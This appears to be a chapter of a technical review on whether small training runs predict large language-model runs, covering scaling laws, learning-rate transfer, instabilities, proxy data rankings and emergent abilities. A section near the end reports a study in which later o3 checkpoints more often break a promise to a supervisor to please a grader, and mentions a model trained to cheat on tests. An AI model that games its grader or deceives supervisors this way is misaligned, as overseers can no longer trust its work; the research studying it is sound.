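Errors in the floor can matter even more. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, repeatedly fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but gave very different floors. Far enough beyond the data, a comparison between two recipes depends almost entirely on their estimated floors. This affected their comparison of two positions for the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. The design that scaled worse in their experiments appeared to win eventually if they fitted a separate floor for each design, but not if they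 assumed a common floor.

Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues found no visible law when they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. A law emerged at 64, but they needed 256 to predict larger models accurately. Trying that many is practical with small models because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, and a single billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 65,536 of these small runs. Poor tuning may also explain why other researchers have found laws from small models unreliable. Choices about tuning and which parameters to count contributed to the disagreement between the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022.

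### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. According to König and colleagues, DeepSeek later did the same for a 67-billion-parameter model, using runs with a thousandth of the computation.

Some developers now publish their forecasts before they know the result. Besides the rehearsal forecast described earlier, Marin made one for Delphi, a set of models built to study scaling. The largest Delphi model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the models in the set, reports that the forecast for the largest was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The forecast took 1/300 of the computation used in the run. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports fixing the constants of its scaling laws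 before training models beyond the fitted range. Every prediction was within 0.5%, and the average error was 0.32%.

Researchers can also forecast the whole loss curve. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, build on the finding that models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter have loss curves of nearly the same shape, if the developer adjusts the learning rate suitably. After subtracting a constant from each curve and dividing by its final value, the curves for different sizes almost coincide, so a prediction of the final loss also gives the loss at every earlier point. Bu and colleagues used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout, though that model used only about three times the computation of the largest model in the fit. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports similar agreement across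 models that differ almost tenfold in size.

A forecast curve can show early that something is wrong with a run. With a good forecast, Hugging Face might have caught SmolLM3's bug well before the trillion-token mark.

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run provided a harder test. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) recorded a forecast of the rest of the run on 25 August 2026, when it was 3.8% complete. The paper used TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts missing values in tables, and gave it the records of Marin's four smaller ladder runs and the first few measurements from the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, TabPFN's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. Without the measurements from the large run, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than the scaling law's, so the start of the large run evidently contained information that the small runs lacked.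 The 14 measurements covered training only up to 14.6%, so they are weak evidence of which method better predicts the final loss.

By the Chinchilla constants, at a loss of 2.0, a 0.2% error in the predicted loss is equivalent to about 9% of the computation, and a 0.5% error to about 24%. Forecasts this accurate are good enough to decide whether a run is worth its cost and to notice a serious fault. They could easily miss a technique that saves 5% of the computation, although some errors would cancel in a comparison between two recipes fitted in the same way.

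These forecasts also assume that the training recipe stays the same. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws held only for a fixed mixture of training data. Small runs cannot show whether a law will hold at a larger scale, so developers have to train a larger model to check. Published results probably also make the method look more reliable than it is, since companies have little reason to publicise failed forecasts.

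### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Each unit in a network layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, where n is the width of the layer below. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Developers keep the sum steady as n grows by giving the parameters a typical starting size of 1/√n.

The changes made by training tend to push the sum in the same direction instead of cancelling, because the change to each parameter depends on the input it multiplies. Their total effect therefore grows in proportion to n. Adam, the most common optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. In a layer 16 times as wide, one step changes the output about 16 times as much, so a learning rate that suited the narrow model makes the wide one overshoot.

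The *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, compensates for this by dividing Adam's learning rate in the hidden layers by the width. If 0.01 is best at a width of 256, this rule gives 0.000625 at a width of 4,096. μP also starts the final layer's parameters at a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n, for width n. With the usual starting size, the output scores would grow with width because changes in the earlier layers line up with the final layer's parameters. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) sets out these rules and proves that they work for simple linear networks.

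With μP, a team can search for the best learning rate on a narrow model and, after this rescaling, reuse it on a wide one. Researchers have tested this on language models with up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that μP kept the best learning rate nearly constant as models grew. In those experiments, μP did not lower the loss or make the models more tolerant of a poorly chosen rate.

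### Where learning-rate transfer breaks down

The original version of μP covers only width. Adding layers also changes the best learning rate, because each layer's change alters the input to the next. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis in which the best rate falls as depth^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth the learning rate. This rule depends on the network's design. Researchers have since proposed versions of μP that also cover depth.

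Longer training runs need lower learning rates, but researchers disagree about how much lower. For Delphi, Marin multiplied the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ the number in a reference run. Bu and colleagues derive a rate proportional to the inverse square root of the number of training steps. If the batch size stays the same, a run 100 times as long divides the rate by about 4 under Marin's rule and by 10 under Bu and colleagues'. The teams used different optimisers, which may account for some of the gap.

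Training length also interacts with *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In the standard implementation, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times the decay setting, so the influence of an old update fades over about 1 / (learning rate × decay) steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, which is half of a 20,000-step run but a twentieth of a 200,000-step run. With the same settings, the final parameters of the longer run therefore reflect a smaller fraction of its training. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) describes rules that keep this fraction constant. Bu and colleagues' rule also keeps it constant, by lowering both settings in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the training length.

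Weight decay may explain much of μP's apparent success. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the conditions assumed in deriving μP hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay does more than μP to keep the size of the changes made during training consistent across widths. They conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that developers could largely replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually at first. If they are right, a team that copies μP's rules without matching the weight decay could get poor transfer and not know why.

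An approximate learning rate may be good enough for a large model. When Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of hyperparameters, the share that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. But when Wortsman and colleagues varied only the learning rate, over a thousandfold range, a poor choice hurt larger models more on average. Both results could hold if larger models have a broad range of good settings but fail badly when the learning rate is too high, in which case it would be safer to err on the low side.

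Teams can also predict the best settings directly. *ArchSpace* fits scaling laws for the best learning rate and batch size, but recommends using these predictions only as the starting point for a search. Li and Liu used TabPFN to choose settings from the records of Marin's 3,737 small Delphi runs. On groups of runs whose results they had withheld, the chosen settings gave a loss that was on average only 0.0038 above the best available.

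### Reproducing large-scale instabilities in small models

Before 2023, several teams had reported that large models became unstable with hyperparameters that worked well in small ones. Wortsman and colleagues showed that two of these instabilities also occur in small models if the learning rate is high enough, and that the same remedies work. Researchers can therefore study these two instabilities without training a large model.

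The attention mechanism scores how relevant each earlier token is and converts the scores into weights. If the scores grow very large, nearly all the weight falls on a single token and learning breaks down. QK-Norm, which later rescued Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, prevents this. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model could train at an extremely high learning rate of 0.3.

The other involves the output scores, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Only the differences between these scores affect the probabilities, so the scores can all drift downwards together. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this in a model with just 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. They fixed it by adding a small penalty that keeps the overall level of the scores near zero. Marin's ladder runs used a similar penalty.

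Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They recorded the largest attention score 2,000 steps into each run and found that every run with a score above 10,000 later diverged. A curve fitted across model sizes implied that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the prediction. Full runs took 100,000 steps, so the warning sign was visible after 2% of training.

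Gradients also shrank as models grew, a trend that pointed to a previously unreported problem. At the largest size, gradients were about as small as 10⁻⁸, a constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, so the constant weakened the updates. Reducing it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model's loss.

However, this work covers only slow divergence, not the sudden loss spikes that interrupt many large runs. Marin reports that the 32-billion-parameter run that spiked had followed smooth trials at both 22 billion and 70 billion parameters. Gradients may not give much warning either. The *K2-Horizon* team modelled the chance of a spike at each step and found that the size of the preceding gradients predicted it poorly.

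Some failures depend more on training length or network design than on model size. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces one kind of late, unrecoverable loss spike to the same drift in output scores. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but low-precision chips round large scores more coarsely, and the rounding errors eventually ruin training. A short run ends before this happens, so a small model trained for unusually long might be a better test than a larger model trained briefly.

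*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes failures specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Some experts stopped contributing even though the token counts per expert looked normal. A small model without experts could not have shown this. With detailed monitoring, the whole run had only one loss spike.

### Reinforcement learning

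Scaling curves for reinforcement learning are newer and have had much shorter tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The score is the share of attempts that solve held-out mathematics problems, and C is the computation spent so far. C_mid is the value of C at which half the total gain has occurred, and B controls how steeply the score rises. This curve shape suits a score that cannot exceed 100%.

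A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the score up to 100,000 chip-hours. This is only a twofold extrapolation, compared with 300-fold or more in pretraining. Because the forecast required the first half of the run, it could save at most half of the waiting time, whereas a pretraining forecast can come from small models that train overnight.

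Even a twofold extrapolation can change which recipe looks best. Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches and shorter answers often raised scores early on but lowered the ceiling. When they repeated their recommended recipe three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes may be noise.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. While C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

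score = start + (ceiling − start) × (C / C_mid)^B

Two recipes with different ceilings can have almost the same early curve if the one with the higher ceiling also has a larger C_mid. For example, with B = 1, a recipe that can gain 40 points and has a C_mid of 10,000 chip-hours gains 9.2 points after 3,000 chip-hours, while one that can gain 60 points and has a C_mid of 15,000 gains 10.0. A noisy evaluation could hardly distinguish the two. After 100,000 chip-hours, the gains are 36 and 52 points.

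For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) mostly uses a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time computation doubles. It also reports that a model's pretraining loss closely predicts its score after reinforcement learning, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99. If this holds for larger models, developers could use forecasts of pretraining loss to estimate part of what reinforcement learning will achieve.

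*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped and simpler laws. Both fit the data very well and gave reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the computation, but were more erratic in programming and planning. The case for a general law is weaker outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts in Craftax, a survival game used for research, but the best achievable performance did not follow one simple trend throughout training. The study argues that no scaling law will hold for every environment, because what an agent still has to learn changes as it improves.

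## Whether the better option at small scale stays better at large scale

Developers use small *proxy runs* mainly to choose which of two data sets or designs will do better in the *target run*, the large run that the proxy runs stand in for. This is a different problem from predicting the target run's loss, because even accurate forecasts can rank the two options wrongly if their losses differ by less than the forecast error.

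### When two curves cross

Suppose recipes A and B have these scaling laws, where C is the computation as a multiple of one small experiment:

loss of A = 1.70 + 0.90 / C^0.150

loss of B = 1.70 + 0.95 / C^0.165

B starts with a higher loss, but its loss falls faster. The two losses are equal when C^0.015 = 0.95 / 0.90, which gives C = (0.95 / 0.90)^(1/0.015), or about 37.

| Computation (C) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better recipe |
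|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.600 | 2.650 | A, by 0.050 |
| 10 | 2.337 | 2.350 | A, by 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.151 | 2.144 | B, by 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 2.019 | 2.004 | B, by 0.015 |

A researcher who tested only at C = 1 would choose A, but at C = 1,000, A would need 39% more computation to match B. A researcher who also tested at C = 10 would see that A's lead was shrinking, but couldn't reliably predict where it would disappear. The curves would cross at C = 223 if the exponents differed by 0.010 instead of 0.015, and at C = 15 if they differed by 0.020.

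### How often small models choose the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly identify the better data set. They trained models on 25 data sets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. They ranked the data sets by the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and treated that ranking as correct. The experiments took about 820,000 H100 hours.

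Models with 150 million parameters had a decision accuracy of about 80%. The 25 data sets make 300 pairs, so predictions from the small models were wrong for about 60 of them. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so each proxy run took only about 2% of the computation of a target run.

Some of those errors probably come from noise. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some data sets, so a few pairs may have no clear winner even at full size. The choice of test also mattered a lot. Small models could rank data sets by their scores on ARC Easy with a hundred-thousandth of the target run's computation. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, no method using much less computation than the target run did better than guessing.

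Ranking models of a single size can't predict a crossing, but scaling laws fitted to several sizes could in principle. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting them, and none gave better decisions than single-size ranking for the same computation. The measured curves crossed often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Given the 80% figure, most of the crossings were probably between data sets of similar quality.

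Decision accuracy does not limit how much a developer could lose by trusting the ranking. If the small models rank the worst of the 25 data sets first and get every other comparison right, only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong and decision accuracy is 92%, but the developer trains on the worst data. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out worst cases like this for several common measures of agreement and finds that most published correlations guarantee very little when there are many options.

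The loss from random errors is usually much smaller than the worst case, because they mostly swap options that are nearly equal. Smaller errors make a swap less likely and reduce the loss when one happens. In Viola's simulations, which mostly used results from robot evaluations, halving the errors cut the average loss by a factor of 3.2. Errors that consistently favour one option are more dangerous, and running more seeds doesn't remove them.

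The learning rate can cause such errors. Researchers normally train on every data set with the same settings, as Magnusson and colleagues did, but a developer who has chosen a data set then tunes the settings for it. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared small models with larger ones, of up to 1 billion parameters, that were tuned separately for each of 23 data sets. The study took more than 20,000 training runs.

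At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three small models tested. In one comparison, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of a well-known web data set and a version with stricter removal of duplicates.

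Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by approximating the effect of a single training step:

change in loss = −rate × alignment + ½ × rate² × curvature

Alignment measures how much the direction learned from the training data also reduces the loss on the test text. Curvature measures how quickly that benefit reverses as the step gets longer. Suppose data set X has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 8, and Y has 0.9 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, X lowers the loss by 0.0096 and Y by 0.0088. At a rate of 0.1, X lowers it by 0.06 and Y by 0.07. At very low rates, curvature has almost no effect, so the ranking depends on alignment.

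One recommendation for proxy runs is to use learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are undertrained, but their results give a better ranking of the data sets, and the team doesn't have to search for the best rate for each one. With standard rates, a team that carried forward only the few top-ranked data sets could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available, a very large difference.

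With a very low rate, the ranking may mostly reflect how similar the training data is to the test text, so a team that picked unrepresentative test text would get a stable but misleading ranking. But rankings improved on nearly all the kinds of text and benchmarks tested, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one lucky choice.

### A reversal confirmed with repeated runs

When good text on a subject is scarce, developers train on it several times. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested whether the best number of repetitions depends on model size. They used 100 million tokens of specialised text, and ordinary web text made up a fifth of the training data, so more repetitions meant a longer run.

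On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 gave a loss 0.139 lower. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, 16 repetitions did better than 8 at 50 million parameters but worse at 80 million, despite requiring twice as much training. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions did better by 0.524 over six pairs of runs, and by 0.509 when the researchers repeated the comparison with six new seeds.

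In their model, longer training lowers the loss, but repeating the same text eventually raises the loss on new text of the same kind, and this penalty grows faster with model size. Whether the best amount of repetition rises or falls with model size may depend on the training budget. They cite another study that fixed the number of tokens per parameter and found that slightly more repetition was best for larger models.

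For any two options, the benefit of switching away from the small-scale winner is

gain = (fall in the other option's loss) − (fall in the winner's loss) − (winner's lead at small scale)

Suppose option A's loss is 0.05 lower than option B's in small models. If moving to a larger model lowers A's loss by 0.30 and B's by 0.45, B's loss will be 0.10 lower than A's. Running more seeds at small scale would measure the 0.05 difference more precisely, but not how much each option improves with scale.

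Training at several small sizes gives some information about how the best option changes with scale. Wang and Kanamori used the trend across 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to shortlist three of seven repetition counts. On both medical papers and court decisions, the shortlist included the best count at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text.

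Including the small runs, this method would have taken about 66% less computation than testing all seven repetition counts at 520 million parameters. It still requires three runs at the larger size, which is practical for a medium-sized model but much less so for a frontier one. Predicting the single best count was less reliable. An extrapolation from small models chose 4 repetitions of the mathematical text for the 520-million-parameter model, but 8 worked better.

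The ranking of reinforcement learning recipes can also change with more training, because a recipe that improves quickly may have a lower ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, computing the final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while changing the order of the training problems mostly affected how quickly scores improved. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, scores usually level off only after more training than most researchers can afford, so many of them never see which recipe has the higher ceiling.

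### Loss, benchmark scores and emergent abilities

Developers usually care about what a model can do, and loss is an imperfect guide to that. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. If so, loss is enough to choose between designs. When the data differ, equal loss no longer implies equal capabilities, so comparing data sets requires measuring capabilities directly. Capabilities are harder to forecast than loss. One study that Lourie and colleagues cite found that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

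Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to a certain size and then rise, which extrapolating from small models doesn't predict.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous metrics instead show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance". Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

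| Probability of each correct token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but its score on a benchmark that counts only complete answers barely changes until late, then rises steeply.

This can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and another continuous measure. Both measures still improved only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The paper proposes defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, as abilities that models with higher loss lack.

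The number of abilities that count as emergent also depends on the threshold researchers choose. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises a rule that requires a score above 100 on a formula for sudden improvement. The formula gives only 8.5 for four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

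Chance may also explain some jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that acquired the skill and a group that didn't, depending on the seed. The split also appeared with continuous measures. Suppose the share of models that acquire the skill rises from 10% to 50% to 90% over three sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, and might see it at a different size in a second set of runs.

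A better measure can make small models useful again if a jump comes only from the scoring, but there may be nothing to measure if small models lack the skill. Magnusson and colleagues' results include examples of both outcomes. On two programming tests, using small models to rank data sets worked little better than chance when the models were scored on correct solutions, but reached 80% decision accuracy when they were scored on the probability of the correct solution. The same switch made almost no difference on two mathematics tests.

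The failure in mathematics may have been partly due to how the billion-parameter models were ranked. Models that size solve few mathematics problems, so their ranking by correct answers may have been mostly noise. When they too were ranked by probability, decision accuracy rose above 80%.

### Better measures for small models

Reasoning is especially hard to study in small models. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that a billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was noisy and tended to fall with more training, while larger models improved steadily.

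The rBridge method has a frontier model write out its reasoning for each problem, then measures how well the small model predicts that text token by token. The small model doesn't have to solve the problems itself. Tokens the frontier model was confident about get more weight, which is meant to emphasise the necessary steps over formatting and style.

On the 25 *DataDecide* data sets, rBridge reached 80.8% decision accuracy using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It matched the decision accuracy of other measures with 100 to 733 times less computation. The smallest useful runs trained a 3.7-million-parameter model on 87 million tokens. This takes about five seconds at the chip speed of the earlier worked example, although such a small model would use the chip less efficiently. The rankings covered only two fairly easy tests because even the billion-parameter target models gave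 results that were too noisy on harder ones.

For harder tests, Koh and colleagues followed single models through training and found that rBridge scores from a billion-parameter model tracked the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with average errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the measure contains information about larger models. But predicting how one recipe improves with more data is easier than predicting which of two similar recipes will perform better.

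Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the idea to 80 measures of how a model predicts an expert's solution. Some count how often the expert's token is among the model's top choices, and others measure how uncertain the model is. The researchers used some benchmarks to learn how to combine the measures and tested the combination on others.

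Across 18 reasoning models from different families, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with benchmark results, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge. rBridge worked well when models differed mainly in data or size, but poorly here, where they also differed in design and later training. The best single measure chosen in the same way reached only 0.54, which suggests that no one property of the predictions is enough.

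The new measures also ranked the *DataDecide* data sets as well as direct testing did, with about 10,000 times less computation. Patel and colleagues forecast a model's later accuracy from early in its training, over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of other methods.

Savings this large could make some data experiments almost instant. But a model can recognise a good solution without being able to produce one. Three language models wrote the expert solutions, so a candidate trained on similar text might score well partly because it matches their style. The target models in the data experiments had a billion parameters, far below frontier scale.

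### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues use four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe how such experiments can mislead. The examples in the table apply these kinds of validity to the choices discussed here.

| Validity | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the number of runs? | A lucky seed puts the worse data set ahead |
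| Internal | Did the change cause the difference? | Newer models do better, but both their design and their data changed |
| External | Does the effect also hold in the target run? | 16 repetitions win at 50 million parameters and lose at 520 million |
| Construct | Do the change and the measurement match the question? | A team treats lower loss on web text as better reasoning |

Small controlled experiments have strong internal validity because the researcher decides what changes, and repeating them enough times can provide statistical validity. Their main weakness is external validity. Construct validity suffers when researchers replace the change or the measurement with a substitute that takes less time or compute. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times, which makes it memorise more than it would in a single pass of pretraining, so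 they can overestimate how much private text a normally trained model would reveal.

König and colleagues stress that proxy runs alone cannot show that results transfer to larger scales. As with scaling laws, only a larger run can check whether a ranking still holds. Proxies also cannot be used to study a behaviour that emerges only above their scale.

The full-size run only partly tests whether the small-scale ranking holds, because developers normally train only the winning option at that size and so don't learn whether a rejected one would have done better. This also limits how much researchers, human or AI, can learn from experience about which small-scale results to trust. The large comparisons in *DataDecide* and similar studies fill some of this gap because they train the losing options too.

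### Behaviour that grows during reinforcement learning

Some changes that matter for safety may be small early in training and large later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores their work during reinforcement learning, instead of aiming to do what users or developers want. Ordinary tests can't tell these motives apart when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

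The researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They then gave both versions a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

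A copy of the model saved late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. With about 300 attempts in each condition, a 16-point gap is too large to be chance, so a test early in the run could have detected the tendency, but it would not have shown how strong the tendency would become.

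Across 14 programming evaluations of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also increasingly sided with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. A separate experiment suggests that the kind of training matters as well as its length. Højmark and colleagues measured an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 33 percentage points for another model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

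All the o3 copies came from one run, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from the peculiarities of that run, or show how the tendency depends on model size. It still gives developers a reason to repeat safety tests throughout reinforcement learning, even when a short trial of the same recipe looked acceptable.

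## How long the field takes to learn whether a technique works

A company that tests an idea against its own baseline can often accept or reject it within weeks. The wider field usually takes longer because someone has to repeat the result, compare the technique with well-tuned alternatives, and try it in a large model. This process can take years even when each experiment takes hours.

### The correction of the first scaling laws

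In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as computation^0.73 and the best amount of training text as computation^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and several other large models of 2020 to 2022 ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

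In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, each should therefore be about 3.2 times as large. They estimated the exponent relating model size to computation in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They then tested the rule at full size by training Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of Gopher's 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher on nearly everything they measured, and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on the knowledge test MMLU.

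Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule for the earlier result. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run to lower the learning rate gradually to zero over 131 billion tokens. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the loss at the end of a shorter run whose learning rate has already fallen, so short training looked worse than it was.

This plausible explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then changed one experimental choice at a time. They started from Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent of 0.88, before the adjustment for batch size that lowered it to 0.73.

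| Experimental choice, added in turn | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Settings close to those of 2020 | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning rate's fall to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate, batch size and one Adam setting for each model size (with no fall in the learning rate) | 0.50 |

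The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest, which distorts any trend across sizes. Warmup is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 runs, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For many small models, that was longer than the ideal length of the entire run, so they had to train on extra text to finish it. The fixed batch of half a million tokens also hurt small models, because it left their best runs with only a few hundred steps.

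*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the discrepancy to counting parameters without the embeddings, combined with using small models. Its five test models, which had 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. The two explanations overlap, and the learning rate schedule plays a minor role in both, but they differ on how much warmup and tuning mattered.

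The experiments that resolved the question were short. The largest budget in Porian and colleagues' fits was 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes a little over two hours on the eight chips of the earlier worked example. The field spent two years on the wrong rule because all the runs of 2020 shared the same few flaws, not because the decisive runs were slow. More runs of the same kind would have confirmed the wrong exponent.

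The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate roughly how much computation the mistake wasted. The last column below shows how much computation a run with the best balance of parameters and text would have needed to reach the same predicted loss. The lower figure uses the original constants, and the higher one uses those from a later reanalysis by Epoch AI.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation needed with the best balance |
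|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 42–61% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 32–50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 21–34% |

By this estimate, developers wasted between two-fifths and four-fifths of the computation in these runs and produced models several times larger than necessary, which then cost more to run for every user.

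Developers then moved past the corrected rule too. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of serving users to the calculation and finds that heavily used models should be smaller and train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B trained on almost 1,900. Researchers are still revising the formula itself, most recently in *Skaling* (2026).

### Published improvements that shrank in re-tests

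The 2020 scaling laws came from a careful study by a well-funded team. Most proposed techniques rest on less evidence, and when other researchers retest several together, most of the gains usually disappear.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-tested four years of work on metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Most methods performed about the same when they were properly tuned and tested under equal conditions. One widely cited 2017 paper had used a newer network, ResNet50, while its competitors used GoogleNet. On a standard set of bird photographs, ResNet50 scored 48.7% before any metric learning and GoogleNet 41.1%, so much of the claimed gain probably came from the network. The code for a 2019 paper included a trick that raised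 accuracy by 2 points, which the paper didn't mention. Most papers had also chosen their settings using the test results.

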